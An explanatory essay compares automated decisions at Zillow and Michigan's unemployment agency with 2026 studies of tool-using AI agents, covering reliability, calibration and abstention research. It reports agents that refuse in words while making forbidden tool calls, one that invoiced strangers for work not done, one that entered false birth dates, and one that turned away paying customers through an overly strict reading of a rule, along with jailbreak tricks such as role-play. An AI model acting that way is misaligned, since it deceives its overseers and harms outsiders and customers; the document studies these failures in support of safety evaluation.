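In November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close its house-flipping unit and cut a quarter of its workforce. The losses measure the error better than any published accuracy score. *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021) reports write-downs of $569 million, or about $30,000 per home, an average that makes sense only if it includes homes Zillow had agreed to buy but didn't yet own. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) gives totals of 9,800 homes in stock and 8,200 more under contract, and reports that the company expected to lose 5% to 7% across all of them.

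Accounts differ on the timing of the losses. Kahn gives a $540 million charge for the third quarter, while Michigan Public's *Zillow will stop buying and renovating homes* gives a third-quarter loss of about $304 million. The larger figures probably include write-downs that Zillow expected to make later.

An error of 5% to 7% would be respectable for an estimate on a website, but it is large compared with the margins in house flipping. Bank of America analysts examined more than 300 homes that Zillow had for sale and found that it had first listed them for an average of 5% more than it paid. Overpaying by 5% would eliminate that markup even before renovation costs. Zillow then cut the asking prices by an average of about 6%. In Austin, the analysts found that it was asking 7% less than it had paid.

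Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. The company had kept buying homes as the market turned. For homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, annual growth in the number of sales fell from 48% in May 2021 to about 3%. An algorithm trained mostly on a rising market could easily have missed the change.

There are at least three other explanations. Homeowners knew more about their houses than Zillow did, so they would have been more likely to sell when it offered too much (adverse selection). Labour and supply shortages delayed renovations, so the company held homes for longer. Amit Seru, a finance professor at Stanford quoted by Kiger, says that Zillow deliberately bid more than its model predicted to win market share, and that it bought unusual houses that its model was poorly suited to value.

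Seru's explanation matters most here because it places part of the fault outside the prediction. If managers chose to pay more than the model's estimate, a more accurate model would not have saved them. His earlier research with colleagues supports the point about unusual houses. It found that between 2013 and 2018, most similar companies stuck to standard houses in areas where prices were easy to estimate, and successful ones such as Opendoor and Redfin made a modest gross profit. These companies also made offers based on predictions, but they were more selective about which predictions they used.

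None of these accounts shows how much each cause contributed, but buying so quickly must have made each one more damaging. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. Selling a home is the real test of the price paid for it, so the company was adding untested prices more than three times as fast as it was testing them.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. According to Government Technology, it operated without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015. It compared records, decided that a person had committed fraud and imposed a penalty. In other cases, it flagged suspected fraud and passed the case to an investigator.

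The state's own reviews found extraordinary error rates. In the first, reported in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), officials re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%. The final figures, in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover every case from the period in which the person had not appealed:

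| How the agency reached its finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The state reversed about 44,000 findings in all and set out to refund more than $20.8 million.

The difference between the two rows isn't a reliable measure of the effect of human review, because the computer may have referred cases that differed from those it decided alone. If the two groups had been alike, and investigators had never dismissed real fraud, review would have caught about 86% of the false findings. Because most of the computer's findings were wrong, that would still have left about 12 wrong findings and 15 correct ones out of every 100 cases.

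Investigators also appear to have made some of the same mistakes as the computer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains why officials had reversed 6,872 of the cases with staff involvement by that May. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in five weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the person seems to have worked while claiming, and a reviewer who accepts the averaging will confirm the accusation.

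A reversal didn't always prove the person innocent. Officials reversed the averaged-wage cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to do. In its final account, the agency said that in most of the latest reversals, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The true share of false accusations could therefore be somewhat below 85%. But fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two wage records is poor evidence of that. The same mismatch could have been useful as a prompt for an official to call the claimant. In 15% of the reversals explained in May, the agency changed its decision after reaching the claimant and learning something new.

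If 15% of the automatic findings were correct, penalizing people without review was worthwhile only when catching one fraud was worth more than 5.7 times the harm of one false accusation, a ratio few people would accept. The agency stopped automatic findings in August 2015 and now has trained staff make every decision.

The system lasted almost two years partly because the agency learned of so few of its errors. Only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, went through appeals. The agency also didn't bear the cost of false findings, which could look like successes in its accounts. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund holding penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

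### Why the results differed

Accuracy explains only part of the difference. An average error of several per cent was enough to make Zillow close its home-buying business, while Michigan kept its system running for 22 months even though most of the system's findings were wrong.

| System | Usual cost of a wrong action | When the error becomes visible | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
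| Automatic braking | A brief slowdown, occasionally a crash | Within seconds | People on the road |
| Google's cooling | Wasted energy or a rise in temperature | Within minutes | Google |
| Zillow Offers | About $30,000 per home | On resale, often months later | Zillow |
| Michigan's fraud findings | A penalty and an accusation of fraud | On appeal or in a review years later | The person accused |

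The gains were largest where a wrong action did little harm and people could notice it quickly. A driver can often override a false slowdown, and Google's staff could return to the old rules, so neither system needed to be nearly as accurate as one that buys houses. Both also replaced a human step that was slow or unreliable, since a driver, for example, may not brake in time. In Michigan, giving an official another week to make phone calls would have done very little harm, so the state took on the risks of automatic action for a small gain in speed.

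Zillow and Google both bore the consequences of their own mistakes, which gave them a reason to look for errors and stop. Google looked for errors first and put limits and backups in place before it handed over control. Zillow discovered its errors by losing money, but it closed the unit within weeks of pausing its purchases. In Michigan, the people harmed by the errors had little say over the system, and all the cases were reviewed only after pressure from outside the agency, including from a member of Congress.

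## What changes when a language model is given tools

Researchers can give a language model the same request with and without tools, which allows a closer comparison than cars or house purchases do. In 2026, several teams did this with harmful requests, because developers train models to refuse those in conversation. Such a refusal offers little protection if the same model carries out the request once it has tools.

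### Refusing in words while making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models mock tools for work in fields such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law, then asked them to do things they should not do. In one run, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules, but it also queried confidential patient data and exported a document. Of the seven harmful scenarios in each field, two were direct requests and five used a trick to get past the model's safety training, such as asking it to play a character who ignores rules.

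The researchers varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model. Even with instructions to check that each action was authorised, models refused in writing but also made a forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 runs. With instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). An operator who counted written refusals would have recorded all 211 as safe. Under the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden call in 7.2% of the runs in which it refused in writing.

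Claude also had the best overall record, avoiding forbidden calls in 80% of runs with a neutral system prompt, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Claude was safer mainly because it acted less, and it was hardly better at choosing which calls to make.

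Software that blocked forbidden tool calls reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt. It had no detectable effect on how often models attempted such calls, though the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points. In one transcript, Claude recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it but still requested four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would enforce the user's permissions. The controls blocked that request, but nothing would have blocked it in the runs without them.

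Cartagena and Teixeira scored the models' text and tool calls in the same run, so their results don't show what the models would have done without tools. The order of events also matters, because a model may look up a confidential record and then decline to reveal it, which is less harmful than passing the record on.

### The same request in chat and with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing comparison between chat and tool use. The researchers wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. The prompts form matched triples that present a request as ordinary chat, with tools, and with tools plus extra pressure to comply. Each field has five tools, and each tool has a rule that detects a forbidden action in the model's command. Some rules, for example, flag a command if its approval field is empty or contains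 "skip_approval". The 20 rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, so false alarms can explain only a small part of the results.

The main measure is how often a model made an unsafe tool call in response to harmful requests that it refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call on refused requests, with tools | Same, with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
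| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

In chat, Qwen refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests and Llama refused almost the same number, so a chat test would have rated them about equally safe. When the models had tools, Qwen made unsafe calls on about 150 of the requests it had refused, and Llama did so on about 67.

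A refusal in chat helps somewhat to predict whether a model will make an unsafe tool call. The published rates imply that Llama made unsafe calls on about 48% of the requests it had not refused in chat, roughly twice its rate on those it had refused. Qwen's rates were 62% on requests it had not refused and 52% on those it had, so its refusals would have been little help in predicting unsafe calls.

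Command R came out best for much the same reason as Claude. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Adding safety reminders to the system prompt reduced the rate of unsafe tool calls on refused requests from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. The reminders are worth including because they take almost no effort to add.

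### A weaker refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues also measured a refusal signal inside the models. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists separately for harmful and harmless chat prompts, and called the difference between the two averages the refusal direction. The strength of a new prompt's refusal signal is how far its numbers lie along this direction.

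Giving the models tools weakened this signal in all of them except Llama. In all five models, a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call had a weaker signal than a randomly chosen run without one 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

To test whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it in each tool run to its strength in the matching chat prompt. If the weaker signal were the only cause, this should have eliminated nearly all the unsafe calls. It eliminated only 13% in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R. It eliminated 90% in Gemma, although Gemma had made few to begin with.

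Most of these calls disappeared because the model stopped calling tools; it rarely made a safer call instead. When Qwen still called a tool after the reset, the call was unsafe 89% of the time. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts much more than which action it takes, which makes it a crude control. In Mistral and Llama, a signal strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of calls on harmless requests.

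The rest of the gap may exist because refusal also depends on other directions or layers that the reset left unchanged. The refusal direction may also be misnamed, since deleting it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat, when it should have made them refuse less. The prompts with tools also specified which tools to use, while the chat prompts didn't mention any, so some of the difference may come from the wording rather than the tools.

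### Can training on words change actions?

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven small open models on 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page. The models' only tool could read pages. When they called it on these requests, they also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time, with rates ranging from 0% for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo.

Reading a page does no damage by itself, so the researchers also scored the final answers. On average across the models, 74.5% of the answers that followed a tool call were harmful. Mistral-7B rarely used the tool, but it still gave harmful answers from its own knowledge in 64.5% of its runs without a call.

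They then trained each model on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none of which included tool calls. In three models, harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still used the tool on at least 95% of harmless requests. The other four lost some or all of their normal tool use, or produced broken commands. Each model was trained only once, so this is early evidence, but it does show that training on words can narrow the gap between a model's words and its actions, though not dependably enough for a developer to skip testing the actions.

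The rates in these three studies probably don't apply to today's best agents. The open models have only 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the leading models in *Mind the GAP* date from February 2026 or earlier. Simulated tools also show only what a model attempts. Cartagena and Teixeira's tools returned all their data in response to any request, and Gupta and colleagues recorded commands without running them. A real bank's software might reject a transfer with an empty approval field.

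Scoring is another source of error. Cartagena and Teixeira found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". A language model that checked a sample agreed with the search 97.1% of the time, and nearly all the disagreements were refusals the search had missed, so the true number of mismatches may be higher. But in four of the six fields, they counted any call to a data tool as forbidden, regardless of how the data would be used, which could make their count too high. Gupta and colleagues used a language model instead of a keyword search to judge refusals, and they also found a gap.

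### Agents in charge of real money

Most of an agent's work consists of legitimate decisions, and testing it with harmful requests reveals little about how well it makes them. Several companies have tried to assess this by having agents run real businesses.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message. It quickly found suppliers for unusual products and refused orders for harmful ones. But it passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and let people talk it into discounts. Anthropic traces the steepest fall in the shop's value to a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius priced below cost. If Claudius had only suggested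 prices, a person could have checked them against the invoices before they took effect.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A person still had to approve every purchase. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required research one of its most effective changes, but it changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

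Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. They were about to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

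Customers who looked for weaknesses kept finding them. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock.

Andon Labs then gave agents much more authority. In April 2026, it opened a San Francisco store run by an agent called Luna, with $100,000 and a three-year lease. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed people and hired them, but also made scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna first needed a reminder of the policy it had written. The store was still losing money in September.

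Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, has a similar record managing a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained permits for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In about a month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

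Mona did best at one-off tasks with a clear result, such as getting a permit, and worst at repeated decisions that depended on earlier ones. Andon Labs says Mona struggles with these decisions because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it loses track of an order once the record drops out of that text.

### Losses that fall on other people

An agent's balance can also fail to reflect harm to outsiders. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent ran a phone app for 24 hours. It made several sound changes to the code, and the app grew from 61 to 66 users, but the app earned nothing and the agent's balance fell from $350 to $250.50.

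In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and spent about $360, plus about $2,800 for running the models. They also sent 2,797 spam emails and billed strangers $12,431. An agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent most of those bills, for work it had not done, after email providers blocked its messages. The researchers cancelled the invoices immediately. The $300 limit capped the researchers' losses but did not restrict how much the agents could try to take from other people.

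Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is the newest of these trials. Three current models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours from 30 November 2026. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results, which leave out the cost of running the models:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
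|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have done better. Astra came closest to doing nothing, spending little on advertising and turning away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Neon was the most independent of the three agents, but it twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

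Fable's result is more promising than its second place suggests. Its five businesses took in $698 and lost about $1,015, so they must have spent about $1,713. Only 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640 and nearly covered the spending, assuming the extra orders were the same size and cost nothing to fill. But each model ran only five businesses for three days in the run-up to Christmas, which is too little evidence to predict how any of them would do over a year.

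Models do much better at running simulated businesses. On the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ends a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average of about $15,500. The two tests differ in length and in the work involved, so their totals aren't comparable. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra's failure to sell anything shows that success in a simulation may be a poor predictor of success with real customers.

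### Why teams of agents check less

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and one might expect the agents to catch one another's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents, one project manager and eight programmers. In each comparison, all the agents ran on the same Claude model.

In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions ask for a program that catches at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program can meet both targets, so the agents have to choose between saving money and saving lives. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis. An average of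 $1,000 pays for treating only 14 people, which would catch at most half the cases, and catching the required 27 costs at least $1,445 per patient.

Programs built by teams of agents missed more patients than those built by a single agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 16 to 17 fewer of the 28 patients, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two less capable models. But greater capability doesn't always widen the gap. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

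Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents, even though any of nine agents could have done them. Agents often kept to their assigned part when they saw a problem elsewhere, which is usually good behaviour because an agent that acts outside its task can do damage.

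Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program reduced the difference to 18 points, adjusting for whether any agent had noticed the harm reduced it to 17, and adjusting for attempted fixes reduced it to 4. This suggests that the missing fixes matter more than the missing tests, but doesn't prove it, because runs with more fixes may also have differed in other ways, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. In the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

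The researchers also changed how the teams worked, which gives more direct evidence. In the sepsis task, the average gains over an ordinary team were:

| Change | Extra cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 |
| One programmer in charge of safety | 26.4 |
| Safety specification and safety lead | 31.8 |
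| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. It barely affected how often agents tested the program, so it probably worked by making each of them more cautious. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, or telling them to report concerns to the manager, didn't reliably help either.

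Combining a specification with a lead was also the most reliable remedy in the news task, although Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below a single agent. In a third set of tasks, teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical consulting proposals than a single agent did, but with an independent ethics lead, their proposals were more ethical than the single agent's.

All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently. A program that treated everyone would get a perfect sepsis score, because the score counts only the cases caught. Srinivasan and colleagues take the single agent's balance between cost and safety as the target, but a hospital would have to choose its own. It would also have to accept that a safety lead that can change every file can do more damage when it is wrong than a programmer confined to one part.

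## Whether agents are reliable and know when not to act

If nobody reviews the online shop's refunds, its agent should pay only those that are at least 99% likely to be right. To apply that rule, the shop needs a probability for each refund before paying it. An overall success rate isn't enough, because an agent that is right 98% of the time may be nearly certain about some refunds and guessing about others.

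### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the remaining 26.

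Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the request, changed the format of the data, or made tool calls fail at random. After each run they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and an older model, GPT-4o, checked the transcript for broken rules.

| Dimension | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Low in every model |
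| Robustness | How much accuracy survives failed tools, new data formats and reworded requests | High for tools and formats, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | How well the agent's confidence matches its results | Better calibration, mixed discrimination |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Fewer violations in the newest models |

An agent's consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its five runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 therefore scores 1, while one that solves every task three times out of five scores 0.04. Both are 60% accurate, but a company could safely use the first agent by giving it only the 60 tasks it can do.

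Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways. Broken tools hurt the agents' performance less than casual rewording did. On GAIA, several models became much less accurate when the same questions contained typos and abbreviations. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, where an agent that misunderstands a request has only a few commands to choose from.

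The overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little over the two years. Gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, although accuracy climbed steadily on both. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their developers have since released newer generations, so the slow trend may not have continued. The trend was also measured on just two sets of tasks, one of them very small.

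Rabanser and colleagues argue that only perfect accuracy would guarantee reliability, in reply to the objection that agents will become reliable anyway as models improve, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. For consistency, the objection has some force even at lower accuracy. An agent with 98% accuracy can't have an average consistency score below 0.92, so the shop would learn little from measuring it. Predictability would still matter, because the shop would need to know which 2% of refunds were wrong.

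### Why safety stays out of the average

On τ-bench, GPT-4o checked whether agents charged or refunded the wrong amount, made changes the customer hadn't asked for, skipped identity checks, exposed private data or let customers persuade them to ignore a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Severity is weighted 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of the overall average, which rare disasters would barely change, and treat any decline in safety as a violation of a separate, hard limit. For example, an agent that scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and does something disastrous in 1% of tasks has a safety score of 0.99. If safety counted for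 a quarter of the average, the agent would score 0.8475 overall, compared with 0.85 for an agent with the same other scores and no violations.

Reporting safety separately solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is an average. An agent that commits a disastrous violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a trivial violation in 4%, because the scale treats the worst outcome as only four times as bad as the mildest. A company should also look at the number of severe violations.

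The researchers also want more autonomous agents to meet higher reliability requirements. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but is unacceptable on its own. A programmer who reads every suggestion can discard the bad ones, but an unattended agent's output takes effect without review. As with the clerk who checks refunds, the lower requirement for assistants is justified only if the person actually catches errors.

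### Knowing which tasks will fail

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination, the ability of an agent to tell its likely successes from its likely failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

The detailed plots in Rabanser and colleagues' study make the τ-bench result look much weaker. Every agent was severely overconfident there, though newer Claude models were a little less so. For most models, keeping only the runs with the highest confidence gave no better accuracy than dropping runs at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. So discrimination on τ-bench seems to have improved from almost none to very little, and with 26 tasks even that could be partly luck. On GAIA, most models' confidence was somewhat useful, but it was not becoming more so.

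This is bad news for the shop, because τ-bench is the set of tasks that most resembles paying refunds.

Another problem is that the agents rated their confidence after finishing, when a τ-bench agent would already have issued the refund. A low rating could prompt someone to inspect the payment but couldn't prevent it.

### Asking for confidence at every step

An agent can instead state a numerical confidence with each proposed action, so that software can read it before running the action. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1 and four open models. The tasks came from a simulated shop, a text-based household game and copies of 11 real websites.

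Every model's confidence exceeded its success rate. For GPT-5.1, the average gap ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the tasks and the prompt. Some of this gap may arise because Matsnev defines the rating as confidence that an action moves the task forward but compares it with the success of the whole task. An agent can take a good step in a run that later fails.

The ratings were more useful for ranking runs. With the simplest prompt, a successful run ended with higher confidence than a failed one 86% of the time in the simulated shop and 85% of the time in the household game, compared with 50% by chance. On the copied websites, the figure was 42%. It rose to 71% when the agent could see its own earlier ratings, so whether the ratings distinguish success from failure can depend on the prompt's wording and layout.

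A high ranking score can also be misleading. One method rates a whole run by multiplying the confidence from every step and adjusting for the number of steps. In the household game, this method ranked GPT-5.1's successful runs above its failed ones 90% to 96% of the time. Matsnev then replaced the confidence ratings with random numbers and still got 92% to 94%. Ranking runs by their length alone gave 96% to 99%. Failed runs took longer, and nobody knows how long a run will take when deciding whether to allow its first action.

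Matsnev also tried to make the ratings more informative by splitting each into two numbers, one for the action and one for whether the request is clear enough. If the request seems too vague, the agent must ask the user a question. The distinction is sensible because a difficult refund calls for caution even when the request is clear, whereas the agent should ask for the order number if it is missing.

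To test it, Matsnev removed details from half of the requests. In the household game, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the vague requests, and 94% of the requests it asked about were vague. In the simulated shop, it asked about only 11% of the vague requests, and most of its questions were unnecessary. GLM-4.7, an open model, asked about 83% of the vague requests there. Across all models and tasks, the split rating lowered the average success rate from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev attributes the drop to agents spending effort on the ratings instead of the task.

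### Training confidence on the final outcome

If prompting can't get a model to report its confidence accurately, training might. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely the whole attempt is to succeed. In the main version, the reward is based on the squared gap between the confidence stated at each step and the outcome of the whole attempt. Other researchers have used the same kind of reward for single answers. A correct prediction of failure earns as much as an equally confident, correct prediction of success.

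Using the final outcome avoids having to decide whether each step was right, which is often impossible when many routes lead to the same goal. It also matches what an operator wants to know when deciding whether to let an agent continue.

The model practised in the household game, with six attempts at each task. Before training, its average confidence was 47.5%, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but the failed ones took many more steps. After training with four versions of the reward, average confidence fell to between 8% and 16%, and the average gap between confidence and results fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12.

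Much of that improvement came from the model learning to predict a low chance of success, since it usually fails. A model that predicted a 5.7% chance of success at every step would have been almost perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between actions.

The training also improved, by a smaller amount, how well the agent's confidence distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. In the first three steps of an attempt, the chance that a step from a successful attempt had higher confidence than one from a failed attempt rose from 69% to between 74% and 79%. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. These figures come from few tasks and have wide margins of error. The training didn't make the agent noticeably worse at the tasks.

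Hathidara found that the gain came mostly from the model spotting which tasks it would fail. When two attempts at the same task ended differently, the trained model was no better at telling them apart than before. In a second text game, the model did improve at this in the first few steps, but the improvement vanished over the full attempt. For the shop, such training could help send difficult claims to a clerk at the start, but it would do less to stop the agent from botching an easy claim.

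In another test, which used recordings of earlier runs, training raised the ranking score of the model's confidence from near chance to between 68% and 85% in three environments. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 79% to 86%, and it matched or beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. Some of the model's advantage remained after Hathidara adjusted for both factors, so the model had learned something beyond them. Still, sellers of confidence scores should have to show that their scores beat such a simple formula.

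Qwen2.5-7B, released in 2024, failed four times out of five. A stronger agent may be able to learn more about its own failures, but it will have fewer to learn from.

### Testing whether agents hold back

An agent can abstain, by not acting or by asking a person first, without stating a probability. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, and the agent should complete one and abstain from the other. The detail might be a missing order number, a contradiction between two records, a broken tool or a "do not delete" tag that the agent finds halfway through the task.

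An agent passes a pair of tasks only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%. On tasks that change something, software also checks whether the agent made the critical tool call, so refusing after making the call doesn't count as a refusal.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 effectively tied for first among 17 models, passing 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs. The average was 45.7%. Agents completed about 81% of the tasks they should have completed, but correctly held back on only 59% of the tasks they should not have completed.

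One of the eight categories covers high-stakes actions, meaning irreversible ones with serious consequences. The researchers often created the risky version by enlarging the request, for example from one person to a whole team. The average score in this category was about 36%, and individual models ranged from 6.7% to 53.3%. The published figures also imply roughly how often each model completed the ordinary version:

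| Model | Both versions right | Ordinary version completed | Held back on the risky version, after completing the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 89% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43% | 85% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 67% | 10% |

Gemini has the highest score, but a shop that loses 99 times as much from a wrong payment as it gains from a right one would probably prefer Opus. Even Opus failed to hold back properly on more than a fifth of the risky versions.

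The scores somewhat exaggerate the danger. An agent that stops without explaining why fails the test even though it has done no harm, and this happened in about 18% of all runs in which an agent should have held back. If these silent stops counted as passes, the best overall score would rise to about 75%. Some high-stakes cases are also debatable, since a customer who does want ten of something may not appreciate being asked about it.

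More worryingly, the agents were hardly more careful when a task would change something than when it only called for a report. They refused or raised a problem in 63% of the first kind of task and 62% of the second. An agent should need more certainty before acting when an error would do more harm, but these agents showed little sign of working that way.

Some agents noticed the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared during the task, the agent had received it in a tool's reply before failing, so giving these agents more information would not have been enough.

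### Does acting well make an agent worse at stopping?

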